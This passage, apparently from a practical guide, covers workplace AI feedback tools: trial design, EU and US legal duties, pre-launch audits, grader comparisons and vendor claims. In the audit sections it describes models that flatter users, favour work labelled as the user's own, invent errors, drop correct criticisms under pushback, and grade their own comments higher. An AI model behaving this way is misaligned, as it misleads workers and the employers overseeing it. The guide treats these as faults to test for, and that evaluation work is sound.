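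This trial has no group without coaching, so if both groups improve equally, it cannot show whether the coaching worked or people improved with time. Equal improvement also would not show that the coaches are equally good, because the trial can reliably detect only differences of at least a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Differences are even harder to detect in supervisors' ratings, because with a reliability of 0.52, a true difference in performance of *d* = 0.5 would appear as only about 0.36.

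*AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (2026) proposes a trial in which some consultants would have a human-led team coach, some would have a weekly conversation with an AI agent, and some would have neither. The main outcome would be their usual performance ratings. Both kinds of coaching are designed mainly for listening to employees, so the results would apply only partly to tools that give them feedback.

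### Matching the tool to the task

For reflection on goals, a written questionnaire with a promised follow-up is a sensible first choice. It costs almost nothing, and nobody has yet shown that a chat coach produces clearly more progress than a questionnaire does. A chat coach may be worth buying if staff ignore forms but will talk to it, so the employer should count how many still use it after a month. For senior managers, human coaching has better evidence, though most of it is the managers' own ratings. Most junior staff will never be offered a human coach, so for them the employer should compare a chat coach with the questionnaire.

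For rehearsing conversations, the employer should choose a simulator that gives feedback, and should also test how the simulated person reacts. For example, one colleague could respond warmly to a simulated customer's complaint and another coldly. If the customer reacts the same way to both, people may learn from practice that warmth is pointless.

People can prepare for some tasks without a simulator. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025), 267 people used a specialised AI coach, ChatGPT or a handbook to prepare for a negotiation. The specialised coach reduced their fear, but the handbook was easier to use than either AI and left people feeling more capable. Some interviewees found the AI's advice long-winded and fragmented. A firm could give people a handbook first and then let them rehearse.

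A tool for improving work that people already do should analyze the work itself, not the person's account of it. It should give feedback on one habit at a time, as the teachers' tool did. If it records meetings, everyone present should know.

A consultant who wants clients to speak more could use all three. She could set the goal with a questionnaire, rehearse open questions with a simulated client and then get comments on the transcripts of two real meetings. A month later, the firm could measure what share of the time clients spoke in meetings she handled without help. If that share hasn't risen, the firm should try something else, even if she enjoyed the coaching.

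## Meeting legal duties when software evaluates workers

If the consultant's firm used transcripts of her meetings to set her bonus as well as to coach her, it would take on legal duties that hardly apply to coaching. Employers in the EU, California and Colorado must, to differing degrees, tell workers about software that evaluates them, explain its results, keep a human in charge, avoid discrimination and let workers challenge the outcome. Several of the dates moved in 2026. This was the position on 5 December 2026:

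| Rules | What they cover | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal data, and decisions made by software alone | In force since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, ban on inferring emotions | Emotion recognition at work | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Software that monitors or evaluates workers | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through platforms such as delivery apps | EU states had to pass national laws by 2 December 2026 |
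| California anti-discrimination rules | Employment decisions that use automated systems | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Decisions without real human involvement | From 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Software that influences employment decisions | From 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027. Products on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Replacing the language model inside a tool might well count as a significant change, but the regulation doesn't settle this.

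Colorado's governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026, replacing a broader 2024 act that had not yet taken effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could still delay the new law.

### Where advice turns into evaluation

Under the AI Act, software is high-risk if it is intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, make decisions about their promotion, dismissal or terms of work, or allocate tasks based on how they behave. The label reflects how much the software can affect workers, so even a very accurate tool can be high-risk.

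In the European Commission's published examples, a program that assesses employees' progress in voluntary training is not high-risk if it gives feedback only to the employee and has no role in appraisals. Another example is an onboarding assistant, which may be high-risk if its output is used in performance evaluations. Similarly, in the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a learning assistant that reports on students' strengths and weaknesses becomes high-risk when teachers also use the reports to decide grades.

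A feedback tool can therefore become high-risk without any change to its software if a manager gets access to the practice scores and uses them for evaluation in an appraisal, rather than for coaching. Because the employer has given the tool a new high-risk purpose, it may also take on the much heavier duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or puts it on the market. A firm that lets managers use a general chatbot to rate their staff could take on the same duties.

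The Act exempts some tools that only prepare for human work or tidy it up. In the Commission's example, a manager decides on a promotion, assigns the ratings and writes the reasons, and AI then improves the wording. But McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* points out that the exemption does not cover systems that profile people (use personal data to evaluate them), so many HR tools do not qualify.

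### The ban on inferring emotions

The AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as the face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Prohibited practices*, a list of examples from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, includes call centres that use webcams and voice recognition to track employees' emotions, such as anger.

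CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* explains that the ban doesn't cover emotions inferred from written text, or the emotions of a call centre's customers. Software may also detect that an agent raised her voice, as long as it doesn't infer that she was angry. But scoring her by the customer's mood still evaluates her performance, so the high-risk duties would apply.

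The Commission's guidelines also seem to allow emotion recognition for training if HR never sees the results and they don't affect the work relationship. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that this exception appears nowhere in the Act itself. The guidelines don't bind courts, so an employer who relies on the exception takes a risk. A practice coach can avoid the problem by commenting on the agent's words instead.

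The California and Colorado rules covered here contain no equivalent ban, but software that misreads the tone of people with certain accents or disabilities could still lead to unlawful discrimination.

### Telling workers and explaining results

The GDPR already requires employers to tell staff what personal data they collect and why. From December 2027, *Article 26* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) will also require employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system, and to tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them. These duties add to existing rules on consulting workers' representatives (*Recital 92*).

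The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. This right applies only to high-risk systems, so it will presumably have little effect before December 2027. The GDPR gives people a narrower right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions made by software alone.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* is more specific. It requires employers to give notice before software materially influences a decision about someone's employment or pay. If the decision goes against the worker, the employer has 30 days to describe it in plain language, state what role the software played and explain how to get more information. A suitable explanation might begin, "Your March bonus is $120 lower because our software found that you skipped the identity check on 14 of 60 calls."

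The employer can give such an explanation only if it has kept the records. Colorado requires employers to keep these records, which may include the software's version number, for three years. The version number is worth keeping outside Colorado too, because a new model can suddenly change everyone's scores.

### Keeping a human in charge

The GDPR generally forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, such as when a contract makes the decision necessary, but workers can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply when managers simply follow a vendor's scores for workers' calls. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording this part of the GDPR,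 so employers should check the current text.

Whether a human reviewer reduces an employer's duties depends on the law. California's privacy rules cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* defines human involvement as review by someone who can interpret the output, weighs it with other information and has the authority to change the decision. An employer with such a reviewer avoids the duties to give notice, access and a chance to opt out. Colorado's law still applies if the score affects the outcome. In the EU, a human reviewer doesn't by itself stop a system from being high-risk, and the AI Act requires the people who oversee it to have suitable training and authority.

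The Platform Work Directive sets the strictest rules, but it only covers people who work through digital platforms. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must review the effects of their automated systems with workers' representatives at least every two years. They may not process any data on workers' emotional state. The directive takes effect through national laws, so a platform has to check whether each country where it operates has passed one.

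### Testing for discrimination

Ordinary discrimination law applies whether a manager or a program produces the rating. California's 2025 rules confirm this for automated systems and make evidence of bias testing, or its absence, relevant when a worker sues. Colorado's new law, by contrast, drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Workers there can still sue for discrimination. The law also voids contract terms that make one party pay for the other's discriminatory acts, so an employer can't rely on a vendor's promise to cover liability for the employer's own discrimination.

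In the EU, most of the testing duty for high-risk systems falls on the provider. Employers must make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. Comparing errors between ethnic groups, for example, requires sensitive data that the GDPR normally protects. Since July 2026, employers may use such data to detect bias if this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic data, would do. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. The law does not require them to use it, but an employer that never runs the tests described earlier will find it hard to show that its ratings are fair.

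### Letting workers challenge the outcome

Workers who can challenge a decision may still have no right to a corrected score. In Colorado, an agent could require her employer to correct a record that credits her with a colleague's calls, but the law doesn't require the employer to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". She can ask for a human to reconsider the bonus decision, but the employer only has to provide this "to the extent commercially reasonable". She can't sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the employer 60 days to fix the problem.

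California's privacy rules generally let workers opt out of automated decisions, but an employer can often offer an appeal to a human instead. In the EU, when a platform worker requests a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

An employer can do more than the legal minimum at little cost. It could let a call-centre agent mark the part of a call where she disputes the score. It could then send that part to a reviewer and correct the score if she is right. The corrections would also give the employer examples of the software's mistakes.

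### The three tools compared

Suppose an employer uses a practice coach whose comments only the employee sees, software that scores calls partly by the agent's tone of voice, and a review-drafting tool whose assessments help set pay.

| | Private practice coach | Call scoring by tone | Review drafting that affects pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU emotion ban | No problem if it comments only on words | Banned if it infers the agent's emotions | Applies only if the tool infers emotions from voice or video |
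| EU high-risk duties | Probably none | Yes, even without the tone scores | Probably yes |
| GDPR rule on decisions by software alone | Doesn't apply | Applies if the score sets the bonus | Could apply if the manager approves drafts without reading them |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Probably don't apply | Apply if scores replace a manager's decision on pay | Apply if the manager doesn't really decide |
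| Colorado | Probably exempt if a usage policy bars employment decisions | Applies if scores affect pay | Applies if the draft affects the outcome |
| Safest change | Keep the results from managers | Score the words, not the emotion | Have the manager set and justify the rating first |

Even using the practice coach carries some legal duties, because it processes personal data covered by the GDPR. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins warns that California's rules on systematic observation may also apply to employers who record workers' audio.

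The review-drafting tool is the hardest to classify. Colorado exempts tools that people use solely to draft or summarise information for certain kinds of human review, but a tool that labels someone "below expectations" before the manager has decided does more than that. If the manager decides first and the tool only improves the language, it probably qualifies for the EU exemption too. That order also makes it easier to tell whose judgement is in the appraisal.

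### Hiding that AI wrote the feedback

Telling the debt collectors that AI wrote their comments reduced the gain by more than a third, so an employer might want to put a manager's name on AI comments. In the EU, doing so would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR's requirement of fair and transparent processing. Once the high-risk duties apply, the employer will also have to tell workers about the system before using it, and a false signature would contradict that notice.

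These laws generally require employers to disclose the system, not to label every comment. An employer can give general notice that software reviews calls and then let a manager deliver a finding she has checked. But since August 2026, the AI Act has required providers of chat coaches to design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

Few disclosure rules in California or Colorado apply to private coaching that affects no decision. But if an employer keeps the software's comments hidden and they later contribute to a lower bonus in Colorado, the employer will have to reveal the software's role to a worker who has just lost money.

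### Two objections

Employers object that these duties cost too much, and EU lawmakers partly agreed. In Regulation 2026/1744, they attributed a compliance burden that was "heavier than expected" to delayed technical standards. It is reasonable not to make firms follow standards that don't exist yet, but workers will wait another 16 months for protection as a result, and longer where an employer keeps an old product.

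Human review may cost less than employers fear, because nobody has to recheck every call. If 300 agents receive a monthly bonus, 5% of them challenge it and each review takes 40 minutes, the reviews take ten hours a month. Documentation and testing cost more, especially for a small firm, but a firm can avoid most high-risk duties by using the tool only for private coaching.

Workers object that human review can be nominal. In one of the Commission's examples, a ride-hailing platform formally has human oversight, but the algorithm sets the pay and appeals rarely change it. Rules that exempt decisions with human involvement can make nominal review more common, because they give employers a reason to add an inexpensive reviewer who doesn't change the decisions. Yusifli, a legal scholar, argues more broadly that the AI Act treats workplace software as a product safety issue and doesn't adequately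 address the employer's power over workers.

Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is a good standard for employers elsewhere too. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. For a disputed call, that means listening to the recording, preferably before seeing the score, so a manager who approves 60 scores in an hour can't be meeting the standard.

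The employer should also count how often reviewers change the software's scores. If about 10% of disputed scores are wrong, a reviewer who catches every error would uphold 50 in a row only about 0.5% of the time. Such a streak would suggest that either the software is unusually accurate or nobody is checking its scores properly.

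## Auditing a feedback tool in use

Counting how often reviewers overturn disputed scores can reveal a fault, but only after staff have received the faulty feedback. An employer can catch many faults sooner by testing the tool on prepared work before launch. The employer then needs a trial to find out whether the feedback improves anyone's work.

### Four tests before launch

An anchor set shows whether a tool's scores match those of experts, but it can miss faults such as flattery and invented mistakes. The tests below check for these faults. Their pass marks are based on judgement, not research, and an employer should make them stricter if scores affect pay.

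| Test | What to measure | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The same work, labelled as the user's own or a colleague's | Average difference in score | Under 2 points out of 100 |
| | How often the user's "own" version scores higher, among pairs that differ | At most 60% |
| Work with planted errors, plus clean copies | Planted errors found | At least 80% |
| | Clean copies wrongly criticised | At most 5% |
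| Weak, average and strong versions of the same work | Pairs in which the better version scores higher | At least 90% |
| | Gap between weak and strong, compared with the experts' gap | At least three-quarters |
| Pushback after a criticism | Correct criticisms withdrawn without new evidence | At most 5% |
| | Wrong criticisms withdrawn when the user disproves them | At least 90% |

For the label test, the employer submits each report twice in separate conversations, once as "my report" and once as "a colleague's report". If the feedback differs in 100 pairs, an unbiased tool would favour "my report" in more than 60 of them, and so fail, only about 2% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini would probably fail, because in Naveed and Fain's similar test it favoured work labelled "I wrote" even when told to put accuracy first.

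The planted errors should be ones that matter, such as a skipped identity check or a wrong total. The clean copies are just as important, because a tool that criticises everything will find every planted error. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two older models looked for three kinds of mistake in 52 student programs. The models often found nearly all the mistakes, but at most 44% of the mistakes they reported were real.

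False alarms do the most damage where errors are rare. Suppose a tool finds 90% of errors and wrongly criticises 5% of clean calls, which meets both pass marks. If 50 of 1,000 calls contain an error, the tool will make 45 correct criticisms and about 48 false ones. To keep false criticisms to one in ten of all criticisms, it could wrongly criticise only about 0.5% of clean calls. If its rate is higher than that, a person should check each criticism before the agent sees it.

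For the test of graded quality, an expert can take 30 ordinary reports and write a weaker and a stronger version of each, keeping the topic and length the same so that the tool can't rank them correctly just by favouring longer reports. Running SyPr on the tool's comments will also show whether the weaker versions receive too much praise.

In the pushback test, someone disputes a correct criticism by insisting, sounding annoyed or citing long experience, but offers no evidence. The tool should stay polite and keep the criticism. The employer also needs cases in which the criticism is wrong and the reply points to the moment in the call that disproves it. The tool should then change its assessment. Without these cases, a tool that never changes its assessment would pass the test, even though it would infuriate the people using it.

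Small tests give only a rough estimate of how often a tool fails. If a tool withdraws 5 of 100 correct criticisms, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. To be fairly sure that the rate is below 5%, an employer needs about 60 cases without a failure.

### Grading the comments

A tool can pass all of these tests and still write comments that nobody can use, so the employer should grade the comments too. Chen and colleagues developed a rubric for this and used it to compare OpenAI's o1 model with nine teaching assistants on a university programming course. Students had explained in plain English what a short piece of code does. The model commented on all 90 answers and each assistant on 30. Three of the researchers then graded the 360 comments without knowing who or what had written them. They gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each of the following:

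- acknowledging what the student got right
- identifying an error
- giving guidance that would improve the answer
- not giving the answer away
- addressing the student in clear, conversational language.

The model's comments averaged 8.50 out of 10. The assistants' averages ranged from 5.97 to 9.63, and only two averaged higher than the model. The model was also more consistent, with 79% of its comments scoring at least 8, compared with 62% of the assistants'. Length may have helped, but the assistant who wrote the longest comments averaged only 7.80. The assistants' experience on the course made no visible difference to their scores.

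These results probably overstate how well the model did a little, because the researchers had refined the rubric partly by reading feedback from models. No student received the comments, so the grades measure only how well the comments fit the researchers' idea of good feedback. But o1 dates from 2024, and a current model would presumably do at least as well.

The researchers also had o1 grade all the comments with the same rubric. Compared with the researchers, o1 scored its own comments higher and the assistants' comments lower, and it reversed the order of two assistants. Agreement on total scores, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.55 to 0.58 between pairs of researchers but 0.31 to 0.41 between o1 and each researcher. An employer who relied on such a grader to compare a tool's feedback with managers' feedback would overestimate the tool's advantage.

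Switching to a different model grader may not remove this bias. Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that model graders favour text that is predictable to them, and the same text tends to be predictable to models with similar training. Human graders don't have this reason to prefer a model's writing. They do disagree with one another, but averaging several people's grades removes some of the noise.

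An employer could ask three people who know the job to grade 100 comments, half from the tool and half from managers, in random order and without names. If a model grades the same comments, the employer can see how much higher or lower it rates each kind than the people do. The employer can then use the model for routine checks and correct for this bias.

The rubric needs some changes for use at work. Hiding the answer makes sense for a student who is about to try again, but a support agent may need the exact words to say. A better criterion at work would be whether every statement about the person's work is true. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier study of 30 explanations GPT-3.5 wrote for errors in students' programs. Of these, 28 identified a real error, but 15 contained at least one false statement.

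Average scores can hide serious faults. The researchers found that a zero on any criterion made a comment unacceptable, yet a comment with four 2s and a 0 still totals 8. The employer should therefore count the comments that score a zero, such as those that praise something the person got wrong.

### Designing a trial

Even well-written feedback may not change how people work. In a trial that Chen and colleagues summarise, Meyer and colleagues had 459 secondary pupils write an essay in English, a foreign language for them. Some received feedback from GPT-3.5, and the others only a general instruction to revise. All the pupils then wrote a second essay on a new topic.

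| Outcome | Effect of the feedback, *d* |
|---|---|
| How useful pupils found what they received | 1.19 |
| Motivation for future writing | 0.36 |
| Quality of the revised essay | 0.19 |
| Quality of the new essay | 0.13 (not statistically clear) |

The effect on usefulness ratings was about nine times the effect on the new essay. Part of that gap arose because the comparison group had so little to rate, but anyone relying on those ratings would still have badly misjudged how much pupils learned.

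For a trial at work, the employer randomly chooses who gets the tool now and who gets it later. The comparison group should keep its usual feedback, because that is the real alternative to the tool. In a call centre, the employer could measure four outcomes:

- Job results, such as the share of customers who call back about the same problem.
- Later unaided performance, measured on new calls a month or more after the feedback, with the tool off for both groups.
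- The self-assessment gap, measured by the bias and Brier score of agents' predictions.
- Satisfaction, from a short survey.

The employer should report the four outcomes separately and name the most important one before the trial starts. If the tool has no effect and the outcomes are independent, there is still a 19% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the 5% level. The analysis must include people who stop reading the feedback.

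To compare two equal groups, the employer needs about

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*. Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires about 392 people per group, while an effect of 0.41, the average in Kluger and DeNisi's meta-analysis, requires about 93.

Planning for an effect of 0.41 is unwise because the trials with health professionals suggest an effect of about 0.2. With 93 people per group, the employer would have only a 28% chance of detecting an effect that small. Any statistically significant estimate would be at least 0.29, so the trial would either miss the benefit or exaggerate it.

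Several features of a workplace change the number needed for an effect of 0.2:

- *Teams.* If agents share tips, the employer should randomise whole teams. With teams of 20, and 5% of the variation in performance lying between teams, each group needs about 764 people, or 39 teams.
- *Past results.* If earlier performance correlates at 0.7 with later performance, adjusting for it cuts the requirement from 392 to about 200.
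- *Non-use.* If only half the staff use the tool, the average effect halves and the trial needs four times as many people.

A firm with 60 agents can reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.72 standard deviations. Its pilot can reveal malfunctions but is too small to show whether the tool has a modest benefit. To learn that, the firm would do better to ask the vendor to run one trial across several customers.

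### Testing people without the tool

People may do better work with a tool without learning anything from it. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* Park's Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), gives the details. The researchers gave 90 randomly chosen lawyers a Google writing tool that could suggest text, comment on a draft as an editor or expert might, and point out inconsistencies. The other 43 worked without it. Attorneys from another firm graded everyone's work on set tasks without knowing who had the tool.

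| Task | Who used AI | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a patent, after about 10 days | The AI group | +0.34 |
| Draft a patent, after about 90 days | The AI group | +0.38 |
| Correct a faulty draft, after about 90 days | Nobody | +0.45 for senior lawyers, no average gain for juniors |

Junior lawyers, those with less than seven years' experience, gained more than senior ones on the drafts. A firm that examined only the drafts would have concluded that the tool helped juniors most, but on the task without AI, juniors showed no sign of having learned more on average. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that the juniors' scores on that task included both more strong ones and more weak ones. Some may have learned a lot while others came to depend on the tool.

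This finding about juniors is very uncertain because only 24 of them did the task without AI, and seven of those came from the comparison group. A rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so juniors may have gained or lost considerably. The apparent difference between juniors and seniors could also be due to chance.

In the task without AI, the lawyers corrected a draft rather than writing one, and they did this only at the end. The plan Autor registered in 2025, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, included a correction task in both rounds, which would have shown how much each lawyer improved. An employer should give everyone the same kind of unaided task before and after the trial. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that Google funded the work and that the firms draft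 patents for Google.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* that Autor has warned young professionals about "the illusion of competence". An agent who resolves more calls with the tool might expect to do equally well without it. Comparing agents' self-assessments with their actual performance on unaided work would detect this illusion.

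In other studies, AI assistance has both lowered and raised later unaided performance. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews a school experiment in which unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48% but lowered results on a later exam without it by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the loss. In another experiment, ordinary AI tools raised undergraduates' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain lasted at least a week. An employer therefore can't infer unaided performance from assisted performance. Riva and colleagues recommend measuring unaided skill to monitor the organisation, not to screen individuals. Limiting the test to this use should also make staff less afraid of it.

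### Reading a vendor's claim

Vendors rarely offer evidence from trials like these. Valence's *How Delta used AI coaching to improve performance reviews* (2026), for example, reports that 96% of managers would recommend its AI coach, Nadia, and that weekly return usage was 75%, but neither figure measures performance.

Valence's *Does AI coaching move performance?* (2026) makes a more ambitious claim. It reports a study of 11,000 employees at a large technology company, in which "power users" of Nadia had 31% higher odds of moving up a performance band. Power users were those who used Nadia regularly, on varied topics and with plenty of thought of their own. Valence's recorded webinar *AI Power Users* identifies the company as Analog Devices.

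Odds are easy to misread. Suppose 20% of other employees move up a band. Their odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Odds 31% higher are 0.3275, which is a probability of

0.3275 / (1 + 0.3275) ≈ 24.7%.

On that assumption, about five more people in every 100 move up. The webinar describes power users as "31% more likely" to move up, which would mean that 26.2% of them do. A buyer should ask which figure is right and what the actual starting rate was.

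The study had some controls. It covered people who first used Nadia between the 2024 and 2025 ratings, compared each person's rating before and after, and compared people who started in the same rating band. Among low performers, power users were more than twice as likely as nonusers to reach "meets expectations", while in the middle band they were 21% to 23% more likely to move up. Neither the webinar nor the newsletter mentions any adjustment for job, seniority or manager, so a buyer should look for one in the full report.

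Such an adjustment matters because people chose how much to use Nadia. Managers were nearly three times as likely as other staff to become power users. Valence's earlier presentation, *AI Coaching & Performance Data*, reported that 47% of power users were in the top rating category, compared with 37% of casual users. But people who were already doing well, or who wanted a promotion, may have used the coach more.

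The definition of a power user adds to this problem because it includes how much thought people put into their conversations, and thoughtful people probably also do better work. Power users could therefore move up more often even if Nadia had no effect. The cut-off also needs explaining, since one presentation describes power users as the top 5%, while according to the webinar roughly 35% of people become power users. The buyer should ask whether Valence chose the cut-off before seeing the ratings.

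The outcome is an even bigger weakness, because Nadia was part of the process that produced it. Employees used Nadia to write their self-reviews, which managers considered, and some managers used it to write their own assessments. If 200 of 1,000 power users would have moved up a band anyway, and better-written self-reviews persuaded managers to move another 47 up, that would produce the whole reported effect without anybody working better. Managers who like the tool may also think more highly of staff who use it, and power users' teams were twice as likely to contain other power users.

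Jennifer Carpenter, who led the work at Analog Devices, says in the Valence webinar that the finding is "Not causal". But the later newsletter says that linking use to ratings lets companies "directly see if and how AI drives real performance gains", which the study can't support.

Analog Devices began with an invitation-only pilot, so it could have run a randomised trial by drawing the invitations at random and giving everybody else access later. Prasad Setty, who leads Valence's research, argues in the webinar that such a trial is a luxury in a real organisation, because nobody wants to deny staff a useful tool for six months. That is a fair objection to excluding staff permanently, but the pilot already made some staff wait. The best outcome to measure would have been one that Nadia didn't help to write, such as missed deadlines or blind grades for samples of work.

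### Watching the tool after launch

A tool that passed its pre-launch tests may behave differently after an update. During the patent trial, according to Park, Google changed the writing tool's main chat model and updated its features several times. The employer should require the vendor to announce such changes and should repeat the pre-launch tests after each one. It should also run the tests monthly, in case the vendor fails to announce a change, and withhold the test material from the vendor so that the vendor can't tune the tool to it.

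Suppose the tool scores the same 100 pieces of work each month, and its score for any one piece varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. Chance alone will rarely move the average by more than 1.4 points from one month to the next. If the average rises by 4 points, something in the tool has changed.

Scores can also rise because staff have learned what the software rewards, like the trainee who coaxed customers into saying "perfect". To tell gaming from a change in the tool, the employer can rescore some old calls. If the old calls now score higher too, the tool has become more lenient. If only new calls score higher, staff are handling calls differently, and blind human grades and customer outcomes will show whether their work has improved. If the score keeps rising while repeat calls stay level, it is no longer a useful target.

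Where it lawfully can, the employer should also check results separately by experience, language, disability and other relevant characteristics, because an average gain can hide harm, as it did for Alibaba's best-rated agents. Harm is hard to detect in small groups. With 25 people who have the tool and 25 who don't, only effects of about 0.79 standard deviations or more are easy to detect. Checking ten groups also brings a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. If a group appears to be harmed, the employer should therefore check more closely with new data. Meanwhile it should stop using that group's scores for decisions, so that staff don't bear the risk while it investigates.

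Before launch, the employer should write down what would make it switch the tool off, because afterwards people who have paid for the software and defended it will find reasons to keep it. The thresholds below, like the pass marks, are a matter of judgement.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The tool fails a pre-launch test after an update | Restore the old version or stop the feedback that day |
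| More than one in ten criticisms that reach staff are false | Have a person check every criticism, and stop the feedback if the rate hasn't fallen within a month |
| New data confirm a rating error of more than 3 points against one group | Stop using scores for decisions about anyone, and review past decisions |
| Staff with the tool clearly do worse than the comparison group, with or without its help | Switch it off |
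| A trial large enough to detect a worthwhile gain finds none | Don't renew the contract |

The fourth condition requires a comparison group that continues after the trial. The employer could keep a randomly chosen tenth of staff on ordinary feedback and change the group's members every six months. One named person outside the team that bought the tool should have the authority to switch it off.

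Someone must also be able to give feedback when the tool is turned off. If the firm has dismissed everyone who used to review calls, it will be slow to turn off even a harmful tool. A planned week without the tool each year would show whether managers can still give useful feedback, and would provide another measure of how well staff work unaided.
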